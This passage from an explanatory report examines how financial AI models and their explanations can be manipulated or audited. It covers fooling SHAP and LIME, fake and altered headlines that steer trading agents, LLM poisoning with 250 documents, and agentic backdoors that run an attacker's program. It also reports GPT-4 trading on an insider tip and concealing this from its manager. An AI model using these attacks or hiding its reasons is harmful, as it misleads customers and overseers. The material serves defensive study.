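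They acknowledge they didn't test the combination against a model built to fool both tools at once, which is what a lender would build if it knew the auditor used SHLIME. They also didn't test it on credit data or backdoors.

### Explaining from recorded decisions

Rule of Thumb avoids the problem by using a log of real inputs and the model's outputs instead of querying the model with artificial records. It measures how much knowing a feature's value should change a guess about the output. If a lender approves 70% of applicants overall but only 10% of women, learning that an applicant is a woman should sharply lower the estimated chance of approval, so gender gets a large negative importance.

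To find these importances, the method fits an additive model:

estimated output = S(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), over the features j that are visible).

G is the starting guess, fⱼ is a function learned for feature j, and S converts the total into a probability. Random sets of features are repeatedly hidden during fitting, so the functions have to give a reasonable estimate from the remaining features. The functions are fitted once and then used for every record. On German Credit, 100 explanations took 0.4 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for SHAP.

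In all ten of Rawal and colleagues' tests on the three datasets, Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first at least 89.5% of the time. It is also practical for outsiders because it doesn't need new queries. The researchers point out that the EU's AI Act gives authorities access to the datasets behind high-risk systems but normally no right to submit new queries.

The method measures what predicts a decision, which isn't always what the model uses. If postcode closely tracks ethnicity, ethnicity will predict the decisions of a model that sees only postcode. A fairness auditor would want to know that, but it could mislead a validator about where to look for tampering. In a medical example, Rule of Thumb found that a patient's age lowered the predicted risk of diabetes, while SHAP found that age raised it.

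Rawal and colleagues tested only the rule-switching attack, and a backdoor would be much harder to find this way. In the example with amounts ending in 37, a smooth curve fitted to the loan amount would probably spread the bonus across neighbouring amounts, at about 0.2 points each. If no application in the log contained the trigger, no method using only the log could find it. The auditor also has to trust the log, since a lender that supplies it could leave out inconvenient cases.

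### Why a near-zero attribution doesn't clear a feature

In *Crushing the Evidence* (August 2026), Kumar and Kasyap report that they drove a backdoor trigger's attribution close to zero, even for auditors with full access to the model, while the backdoor still worked. They did this on four tabular datasets. Features that matter can also have near-zero attributions in models that nobody has manipulated.

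Suppose a lender's model adds 60 points for a joint application if the applicant is salaried and takes off 20 if they are self-employed. Half of applicants are self-employed, and a share p apply jointly. Take a self-employed person who applies jointly. SHAP averages over two orders in which the features can become known:

joint application first: (1 − p) × (0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20) = +20(1 − p)

employment first: (1 − p) × (−20) = −20(1 − p)

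average: 0.

SHAP gives the joint application an attribution of exactly zero, although this person would score 20 points higher by applying alone. The calculation is correct. SHAP averages the feature's effect in different circumstances, and here applying jointly raises other people's scores, which cancels out the reduction in this applicant's score.

Duplicate information can also make an explanation miss the reason for a decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a missed payment on either of two credit files, and an applicant's files both show the same missed payment. Deleting it from only one file changes nothing, so a tool that varies one field at a time gives each field zero importance, even though deleting it from both would get the applicant approved.

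The totals don't help much either, because many different lists of attributions have the same total. A near-zero attribution therefore means only that one averaging procedure, using one set of comparison records, assigned little to the feature. Testing whether the feature can change a decision requires changing it and running the model again.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that fairwashing is a risk built into every explanation made after the fact, and criticise Baniecki and Biecek for treating it as an attack on explanations. They have a point where the auditor can only query the model, but defences can still help. Detecting the rule-switching attack makes cheating harder, even if it can't certify that a model is free of manipulation.

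### Choosing the comparison data

A manipulator can leave the model alone and change the records that the explanation tool uses for comparison. Suppose a model takes 60 points off for living in one district, whatever the applicant's other details. If a share p of SHAP's background sample lives there, an applicant from the district gets an attribution of

−60 × (1 − p).

The district's contribution is −48 with a representative sample in which p is 0.2, but only −6 with a sample in which p is 0.9, which makes the district seem to hardly matter.

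An auditor might notice such a lopsided sample, but Baniecki and Biecek describe methods that choose a biased sample while keeping it similar to the full data. They also describe an attack on the partial dependence plots of a heart disease risk model, which show the average prediction for each value of a feature. The attackers could make sex seem to matter more or less by changing only three other columns, so a check of the sex column alone would have found nothing wrong.

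According to the same survey, published defences do not clearly address this kind of data poisoning. As a simple precaution, the auditor can draw the background sample at random from records the lender can't edit. This prevents biased sampling but doesn't help if someone corrupted the records earlier.

An auditor who can't query a model sometimes trains a substitute on recorded decisions and explains that instead. The choice of substitute affects the result. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup, comparing The Markup's substitute with one trained using standard settings. Both were right 69% of the time. In The Markup's substitute, whether Amazon owned the product's brand accounted for 85% of the model's built-in importance measure. In the other, it accounted for 26%, and a column of random noise accounted for 23%. A company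 unhappy with an audit could point to whichever substitute made it look better.

### Choosing among true explanations

Explanation tools often disagree, so the provider's easiest manipulation is to calculate several explanations and show the most convenient one, which requires no false statement. Goethals and colleagues note that the provider can switch tools, change a tool's settings or run it again. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, lets the user list the features that may appear in them. If the provider leaves gender off the list, no explanation will mention it.

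Rerunning is surprisingly effective. Suppose an embarrassing feature ranks first in 70% of runs and another feature does so in the rest. Two runs would then disagree 42% of the time, close to the rate for the neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data described earlier. The chance that at least one of five runs puts something else first is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

The recipient sees one explanation and can't know about the other four. To prevent this, the auditor could choose the random seed, or ask for every run and check how much the results vary.

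Goethals and colleagues recommend that regulators require firms to disclose the explanation method and its settings until standards are agreed. They admit this would leave some room for manipulation, because a firm could choose convenient settings from the start. But it would stop the firm from changing them for each customer. If the disclosure was complete enough, others could also repeat the calculation. Patel's comparison of SHAP and LIME is a good example. It gives the software versions and can be rerun with three commands in about an hour. A lender could give its auditor the same details, along with the model and data.

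### Proofs that an explanation came from the right model

Customers usually can't repeat the calculation, because the lender keeps its model secret. A dishonest lender could use one model for decisions and another for explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check for this without revealing the model.

The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's parameters, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the parameters but prevents the lender from later claiming to have used different ones. With each decision, the lender sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model. The customer can check the proof without learning the parameters.

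The method also stops the lender from rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient explanation. The lender commits to one random number in advance, and the customer supplies another. The sum of the two numbers determines the artificial records, so neither side can choose them.

To save time, the lender doesn't prove every step of fitting LIME's simple model. It proves that the result is close to the best possible one, by showing that

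error of the simple model − lower bound on the smallest possible error ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on German Credit, another credit dataset and census data. For standard LIME on neural networks, each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most about 13 kilobytes in size. Producing a proof took 4.85 minutes for a version of LIME that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision.

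These results are good for customers, who could check a proof on an ordinary computer, but less convenient for lenders. At 1.5 minutes each, 1,000 explanations would take 25 hours on a 64-processor server like the one in the study. The models were also tiny, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the random forests, compared with 500 trees in the hypothetical loan model. LIME used 300 artificial records per explanation, far fewer than the several thousand it often uses.

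The proof doesn't show that the explanation is good. If the committed model is the rule-switching model from *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the artificial records still get harmless answers, and the lender can give a valid proof of a misleading explanation. The method assumes that the model's general design is public, so an auditor might notice a separate component for recognising artificial records. A backdoor stored in the parameters would be much harder to see. The lender can also commit to settings that suit it, unless an auditor or regulator chooses them.

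Yadav and colleagues say that their method can't stop a lender from training a model to produce innocent explanations, and that preventing this would require a proof of training, like the one for boosted trees described earlier.

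## Language models in finance: poisoned text and unreliable stated reasons

A credit model takes in a fixed set of fields, and a lender can list who controls each one. A language model can take in news, company filings, e-mails and search results, so anyone who can get a sentence into one of these sources controls part of the input. If the model also places orders, a false sentence can lead directly to a trade. The explanation differs too, because it is often the model's own account of why it acted, which is itself generated text.

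*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the oversight of ordinary trading algorithms, none of which holds for a trading agent built on a language model. The assumptions are that someone has written down the logic, that the system's only memory is the firm's book of positions, and that a validated version behaves the same way until the firm replaces it. A language-model agent may keep beliefs in memory between sessions and can make different decisions on identical inputs, and its vendor can update the underlying model.

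False news was a danger to traders before such agents existed. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026) cite this case in *Fake News, Real Crashes* and note that Robinhood and other American brokers now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. By contrast, few of the firms in the UK survey expected to let agents trade within a year.

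### Headlines altered for one day

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measures how much altered headlines could cost an automated trading system. The system traded ten large US stocks using a neural network's price forecasts and scores from FinBERT, a language model that rates how positive or negative a financial text is. In a simulation covering February 2024 to April 2025, it returned 19.22% after trading costs and an allowance for slippage (the gap between the expected and actual price). Without the news, it returned 7.9%.

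The attacker could alter headlines about one stock on one day. One attack replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters, so the system failed to match the headline to the company. This worked on 99.1% of headlines and lowered the 14-month return by an average of 3.67 percentage points. The other attack added negative words that a web browser hides but a program still reads. It reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines and lowered the return by an average of 3.18 points. In the worst case, each attack lowered the return by 17.7 points. The abstract describes this as a fall in annual returns, but it is a fall in the 14-month total.

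These losses are suspiciously large. All the news together added only 11.3 points to the return, yet losing one company's headlines for one day appears to remove a third of that gain, and the simulation contains far more than three such days. Rizvani and colleagues explain that one changed trade alters how much money is available for later ones. The simulation therefore seems very sensitive to small disturbances. The largest loss came from altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, while altering NVIDIA headlines the next day raised the return by 4.58 points. Comparing the attacks with harmless random edits would show how much of the loss comes from this sensitivity.

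The owner might not notice an average attack, because the system would still make about 15.5%. Explaining the sentiment scores might not reveal the attack either, because the error can occur in an earlier step. On one day in August 2024, the lookalike letters stopped the system from linking any of nine headlines to NVIDIA but barely changed most of their scores. Both attacks should be fairly easy to stop by converting lookalike letters to ordinary ones and deleting text that readers can't see.

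### Invented news

Cleaning up the text doesn't protect a model against false information. Wang and Saxena tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which received market data and news about 15 US stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. An attacker who could only post text in public changed the agent's decision 62% of the time with fabricated information, but only 14% of the time with planted instructions, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier orders. The agent's decisions never changed in 150 reruns without an attack.

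Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision for all 15 stocks every time. Removing either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report reduced its success rate from 100% to 0%, though this test used only one stock. A filter can't simply block such wording, because genuine breaking news uses it too. The agent's fault was not checking whether the report was true, since selling would be rational if it were.

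The effect on returns was much smaller than the effect on decisions. In a two-month simulation with $10,000 of the customer's own money, a single fake report left the customer better off by an average of $30 if the news was good and $125 if it was bad. Repeating fake good news throughout the period added $1,309, mostly because one stock rose sharply, while repeating fake bad news cost $309. The attacker could control what the agent did with most of its buying power, but the market determined whether that made or lost money. An attacker could profit by trading ahead of the agents, but that would take capital, which Wang and Saxena's attacker doesn't have.

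They also compared models on the 12 reports that had worked best against GPT-4o-mini, using three stocks:

| Model | Decisions changed, report marked as adversarial | Decisions changed, report placed first as an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A validator who used only marked reports would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. In a separate test with five attacks, GPT-5, a larger reasoning model, changed its decision in 45% of cases. Stronger models have since been released, so these rates may be outdated.

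Having several analyst models report to one trader model reduced the attack's success rate to 9%, but a debate among equal models left it at 74%. Diluting the fake report with up to 240 ordinary headlines did not help. But these headlines were general market news, and Wang and Saxena did not test whether genuine reports contradicting the fake one would protect the agent.

Subtler falsehoods seem to work less often. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to real news, such as altering a figure or a stated cause, which changed 26.67% of a Bitcoin trading agent's decisions. Their attacker was stronger in one respect, because it could also alter part of the agent's instructions.

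A firm that monitors only profits can also miss an attack. *TradeTrap* (2025) fed coordinated fake news to two kinds of agent. One lost much of its advantage. The other, which followed a more rigid procedure, kept stable returns even though false stories were still driving its decisions.

A firm can limit an agent's permissions. Ren and colleagues describe a design in which the model only proposes a trade and a separate program checks permissions before releasing it. An ordinary agent accepted all 36 attempts to make it act without authority, and one with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20. The separated design accepted none and still allowed all eight legitimate trades. But this design wouldn't stop an agent from making a permitted trade because of a fake headline.

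### 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can also corrupt a language model before anyone uses it, because developers train these models on vast amounts of text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest poisoning experiment as of its publication in October 2025. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a simple backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

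About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, while 100 were too few. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Researchers had tended to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, as in most of the tabular studies described earlier. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because the attacker would need more documents.

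A bank is more likely to fine-tune an existing model on its own documents than to train one from scratch. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

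Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the models' original training text, then trained the models to operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the model download and run a program of the attacker's choice. It survived later training on clean data, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

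When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing the AI provider's name, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Success with the file-path trigger also rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model. A bank's own file paths might be predictable enough for an attacker to use as triggers without any access to its systems.

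These results don't show that 250 documents can plant such an action. According to the paper, 0.1% of the training text was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, and with 20 times as many, it worked on 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be noise. Hu and colleagues didn't try the file-path trigger with these smaller numbers, so nobody knows how few documents that more effective attack needs. They recommend checking commands before running them, because filtering every poisoned document out of the training text would be very difficult.

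### Finding backdoors in open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a bank that uses one can inspect it. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on poisoned models memorising some of the poisoned training data. It samples text from the model to recover possible triggers, without needing to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code, a more variable behaviour.

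The absence of false alarms is less reassuring than it sounds. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13:

0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055.

A bank would also want to know whether the scanner works on triggers that depend on meaning instead of exact words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

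Another approach is to read the parameters without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, using two small models. The method failed when the attacker trained the model to evade it, though traces of the trigger remained in the parameters. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that an earlier method did less well, with a ROC AUC of 0.72, even though it learned from known examples of backdoored models.

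It may be easier to notice a backdoor activating than to find its trigger. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* paper also describes detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave, with a ROC AUC above 0.99. Researchers had planted the backdoors in those models, so the detectors could perform much worse on a real attacker's backdoor. A bank with only black-box access would have to rely on the vendor to run these detectors.

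### How to test a stated reason

Researchers call a model's stated reason faithful if it matches what drove the decision. To test this, they change one factor in the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the model's stated reasons mention that factor.

For example, suppose a validator changes only the postcode in 500 loan applications and the language model's decision changes in 60. Rerunning the unedited applications changes 10 decisions, so the postcode is probably responsible for about 50 of the 60. Suppose also that the stated reasons omit the postcode in 54 of those 60 cases. Random variation probably accounts for no more than about 10 of the 54, which leaves at least 44 applicants whose postcode affected the decision without appearing in the reasons.

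The rerun is essential because a model can make different decisions on the same task. Ren and colleagues describe a study that ran agents on identical financial tasks more than 4,700 times and found that the most advanced models repeated their decisions only 50–96% of the time.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the test and applies it to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, among other tasks. The automated test looks for factors that change decisions but don't appear in the model's reasoning, and corrects for the number of factors tried. Without this correction, a validator who tests 100 irrelevant factors at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five to look important by chance.

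### What the tests have found

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example from income prediction, a task similar to credit scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and cited their occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person's race from white to Black and their marital status from never married to divorced, the prediction reversed, although the explanation had mentioned neither. Because both changed at once, the example doesn't show which one mattered. It is also one of the paper's worst cases, and the paper concludes overall that models' explanations help people predict the models' behaviour.

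Other researchers compare stated reasons with SHAP results. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats a model's reasons as unverified claims and uses SHAP to check them. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) did this for loan repayment and bankruptcy, and according to Ren and colleagues, the explanations did not match what drove the answers. However, two of the models had ROC AUCs of only 0.669 and 0.616 on loan repayment, not far above guessing. Better models might give more accurate reasons. SHAP also has the weaknesses described earlier, so a mismatch doesn't prove the stated reason wrong.

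Language models also give unreliable accounts of what would change their decisions. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that the models' counterfactual explanations usually described changes that would alter the decision but were far larger than necessary. When prompted for the smallest such change, the models typically gave one too small to alter the decision, so a refused applicant who followed it could be refused again.

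Checking explanations against the model's behaviour can improve them. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system that reviews alerts about possible money laundering. The researchers removed important evidence to see whether the explanation changed accordingly. The system scored 0.57 when it only retrieved evidence and 0.76 when it also tested whether changing the facts would change its decision.

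A trading agent's stated reasons can make an input seem more useful than it is. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), agents cited news as a reason for 29% of their decisions, yet removing the news or replacing it with another company's didn't make their results worse. The reasons may still have been faithful, because the news could have changed individual trades without improving them. But an investor reading those reasons would probably have thought the news was helping.

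An agent can also hide the reason for its actions. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, received an illegal insider tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid this from its manager. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight, as advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what they write.

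Ren and colleagues recommend treating an agent's reasons as claims and checking them against records that the agent can't change. They found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision: the inputs and when they arrived, the reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version and any human intervention. US guidance on managing models doesn't fill this gap because it excludes generative AI. In an example from Ren and colleagues, an agent reads a false headline about NVIDIA on day 1, stores the belief that the company's outlook is good, and buys shares on days 3 and 5. If the firm hasn't recorded when the agent stored and used that belief, the firm could discover that the headline was false and still not know which trades resulted from it.

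## Tampering by insiders and suppliers, and what bank supervisors ask for

Most of the attacks described so far took place in experiments. One well-documented case of changes to a financial firm's live models happened at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that manages more than $150 billion and relies on algorithmic models to decide what to buy and sell. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought separate cases against the firm, which settled, and Jian Wu, a former researcher there. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges against Wu, who was already a fugitive when they announced them.

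### What the SEC found at the firm

Two Sigma kept the parameters of some of its live models in a database. The firm knew from 2019 that certain employees had unrestricted access to it, and employees had warned senior management, according to *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, law firm Carlton Fields' summary of the SEC's order. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that the firm took no action until June 2022, when an employee accidentally overwrote several models' parameters. Staff reversed the changes before the market opened. Two Sigma then let only certain engineers access the database directly and required written requests for changes.

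In 2025 Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. It also voluntarily repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Because the firm settled, the SEC never had to prove its findings at trial.

### What the SEC and prosecutors allege about the researcher

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 Two Sigma models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had presented the models as producing unique forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them replicate the forecasts of the firm's other models. The parameters he allegedly changed controlled decorrelation, which keeps a new model's forecasts from overlapping with those the firm already has.

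A simplified version, which is not Two Sigma's own formula, shows why this matters. Let c be the combined forecast of the existing models, and let a new model's raw forecast be βc + u, where u is the part that the existing models don't already predict. A parameter λ sets how much of the overlap to remove:

new forecast = (1 − λ)βc + u.

At λ = 1 only the new information remains. Suppose β is 0.9, and c and the raw forecast both have a variance of 1. The correlation between the new forecast and the old one is 0 at λ = 1, about 0.72 at λ = 0.5 and 0.9 at λ = 0. A firm that adds the two forecasts to decide how much to buy intends to act on c + u, but at λ = 0 it acts on 1.9c + u, so it would bet almost twice as much as it meant to on the old forecast.

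The SEC similarly alleges, on a larger scale, that Wu's changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies, and cost certain clients at least $165 million. A model that copies good forecasts will also look good, which could explain the motive prosecutors allege. By Wu's account, the firm paid him $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021. For 2022 he received about $23 million.

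Wu allegedly made some of the changes undetected and others through the written requests that Two Sigma required. According to the SEC, he knew these requests "would not be substantively reviewed or questioned". That statement comes from the case against the firm, to which Wu was not a party. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, also alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that he tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. When the firm uncovered the scheme, he allegedly changed the parameters again to hide what he had done.

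In a court filing in December 2023, before he was charged, Wu blamed any losses on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly made unapproved changes to models they had designed. The SEC's findings support him on the controls. If unapproved changes were common, the lack of approval would be weaker evidence of fraud, though that wouldn't explain the attempted concealment that prosecutors allege.

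He faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, with a maximum of 20 years in prison for each. On 24 September 2025, West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* reported that he was still at large and that the authorities wanted to seize his apartment. There seems to be no later public report of an arrest or trial.

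### Access and change control

This was a failure of access control, not of an explanation tool. Too many people could edit the live parameters, and the people who handled change requests didn't examine them properly. An explanation of the version Two Sigma had approved could have been accurate, but that version was no longer making the forecasts.

Explaining the live version doesn't always help either. Suppose an insider at the hypothetical lender lowers b, the starting value in the loan model's formula, by 0.06. The estimated default risk of the applicant at 8.4% falls to 7.95%, and the lender now approves everyone whose estimate used to be between 8% and about 8.45%. The order of applicants from safest to riskiest stays the same, so PR-AUC doesn't change. In a SHAP explanation calculated on F, the total inside the formula, only the average output changes. The attributions stay the same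 because each one is a difference between two outputs that have both fallen by 0.06.

A hash would expose this change at once. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and any edit to the file produces a different string. When the validator approves the model, they can record its hash and sign it with a secret key. The server that makes the lending decisions then recalculates the hash whenever it loads the model, and runs the file only if the hash matches. This works even for opaque models, because nobody has to understand a model to check its hash.

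The protection depends on who holds the key, because a model developer who can sign new versions alone can still make any change they like. The signature also has to cover everything that affects a decision, including the parameters, the 8% limit, the code that prepares the inputs, and the example rows that a tabular foundation model uses. Two Sigma kept its parameters in an editable database, and a lender that did the same would miss the kind of change described in the SEC's complaint, even if it signed the program.

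Legitimate changes are a harder problem, especially for trading models that need frequent updates. If a reviewer signs every request without reading it, the review does little more than record who signed. A better request form would show the old and new values and how many decisions would change on a fixed set of past applications. A reviewer would then have reason to question a "minor adjustment" that led to approval for another 300 of the last 50,000 applicants.

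### What a bank can establish about a bought model

A supplier, one of its employees or an intruder in its systems can make the same changes without entering the bank's systems, and a single change could affect every client. The bank may not learn of ordinary updates either. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework*, an industry guide, warns that providers of large language models can change a model's behaviour through version updates or edits to its standing instructions. A test result can therefore become outdated even if the bank changes nothing.

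Contracts, signed files and records of origin each deal with part of this problem:

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The supplier's duties, such as giving notice of changes and allowing tests, and who pays for losses | Whether the supplier keeps to them |
| Signed model file | That the file is the one the supplier released | Whether the supplier put hidden behaviour in it |
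| Record of origin | Which data, code and earlier models the supplier says it used | Whether the record is complete and the data are true |

Records of origin are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a broker's repayment reports turn out to be false, a lender with good records can identify every model version that was trained on them. Without such records, the lender may have to discard every version from that period or guess which ones are affected. But the supplier usually writes the record, so a dishonest supplier can falsify it. Even complete, honest-looking records can't rule out the undetectable backdoors described earlier, so verified training, or retraining by the bank itself, would be stronger evidence.

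A bank that receives only scores from a vendor's server has no file whose signature it could check. It can still send the same set of records every day and compare the scores. If an update changes a share s of scores, n randomly chosen records will reveal it with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With 500 records, the bank has a 99.3% chance of noticing a change that affects 1% of applications, but only a 0.05% chance of noticing a new trigger that occurs in one application in a million. This check takes little effort and would catch most routine updates, but it is unlikely to catch a supplier who deliberately adds a backdoor.

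### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on managing model risk that had applied since 2011. The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

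SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They say validation generally happens before a bank first uses a model, and they stress that validators need enough independence and standing to get changes made.

In discussing how to judge whether a model's design is sound, the agencies suggest that, for some models, "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. A bank could reasonably present a SHAP ranking as such a measure, even though these rankings are poor at revealing backdoors.

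The agencies also expect banks to validate models they buy, using their own staff or outsiders. A bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and should keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The agencies acknowledge that the vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology, but they don't explain how a bank could validate a model properly without them.

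The guidance doesn't mention adversarial attacks, data poisoning, tampering or control over who can edit a live model. It discusses data quality and misuse, but by misuse it means applying a model to the wrong job. Its definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. If an insider added a line to the surrounding software that approved every request ending in 37, that line would fall outside the definition, and the bank would have to rely on its ordinary software controls to find it.

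Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a spring 2026 OCC risk report that lists data poisoning and lack of explainability among the problems of advanced AI. Banks have separate information security duties, which should cover access to a parameter database. But a bank's model validators and its security staff may each assume the other team is checking for tampering.

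SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the regulators were right to stop applying a framework that didn't fit language models but wrong not to replace it. The OCC said in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

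### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, as well as their future potential, so the term includes quite ordinary systems. The framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, while SR 26-2 still covers the rest.

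The OCC has told examiners to judge a system by the harm it could do and how much freedom it has to act, not by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments could therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The same reasoning supports strict controls over a simple loan model that approves applications automatically.

The framework's cybersecurity controls come closer than SR 26-2 to addressing the failures at Two Sigma. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), these include managing access and protecting the integrity of data and models. Examiners may also treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker could exploit. Monitoring may cover not only average performance but also rare events that could cause serious harm.

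The OCC treats testing, supplier risk, documentation and internal audit as sources of evidence that controls are working. How rigorous, frequent and independent the tests should be may depend on the system's importance. Banks may adapt their validation when they rely on a supplier's model or one that changes continuously, and may consider a system's origin when they classify its risk.

These are only considerations for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and has set no enforceable standards in it. The framework discusses model integrity, but it applies mainly to systems that few banks yet trust with credit decisions. Boosted-tree credit models fall under SR 26-2, which doesn't discuss tampering.

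US supervisors are also becoming less prescriptive about suppliers. In September 2026 the three agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, which they now consider too detailed. Banks would still be liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal isn't final, and Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) gives 16 December as the deadline for comments.

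Examiners may have less room to press banks on weak controls. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

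The Two Sigma case gives some support to that warning. Bank examiners don't supervise Two Sigma, but a bank could easily have the same weakness. In 2019 the open database would have looked like a process problem, and the SEC alleges manipulation that began only two years later. An examiner could still argue that unrestricted access to models that direct billions of dollars is a material financial risk in itself.

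### Canada and the European Union

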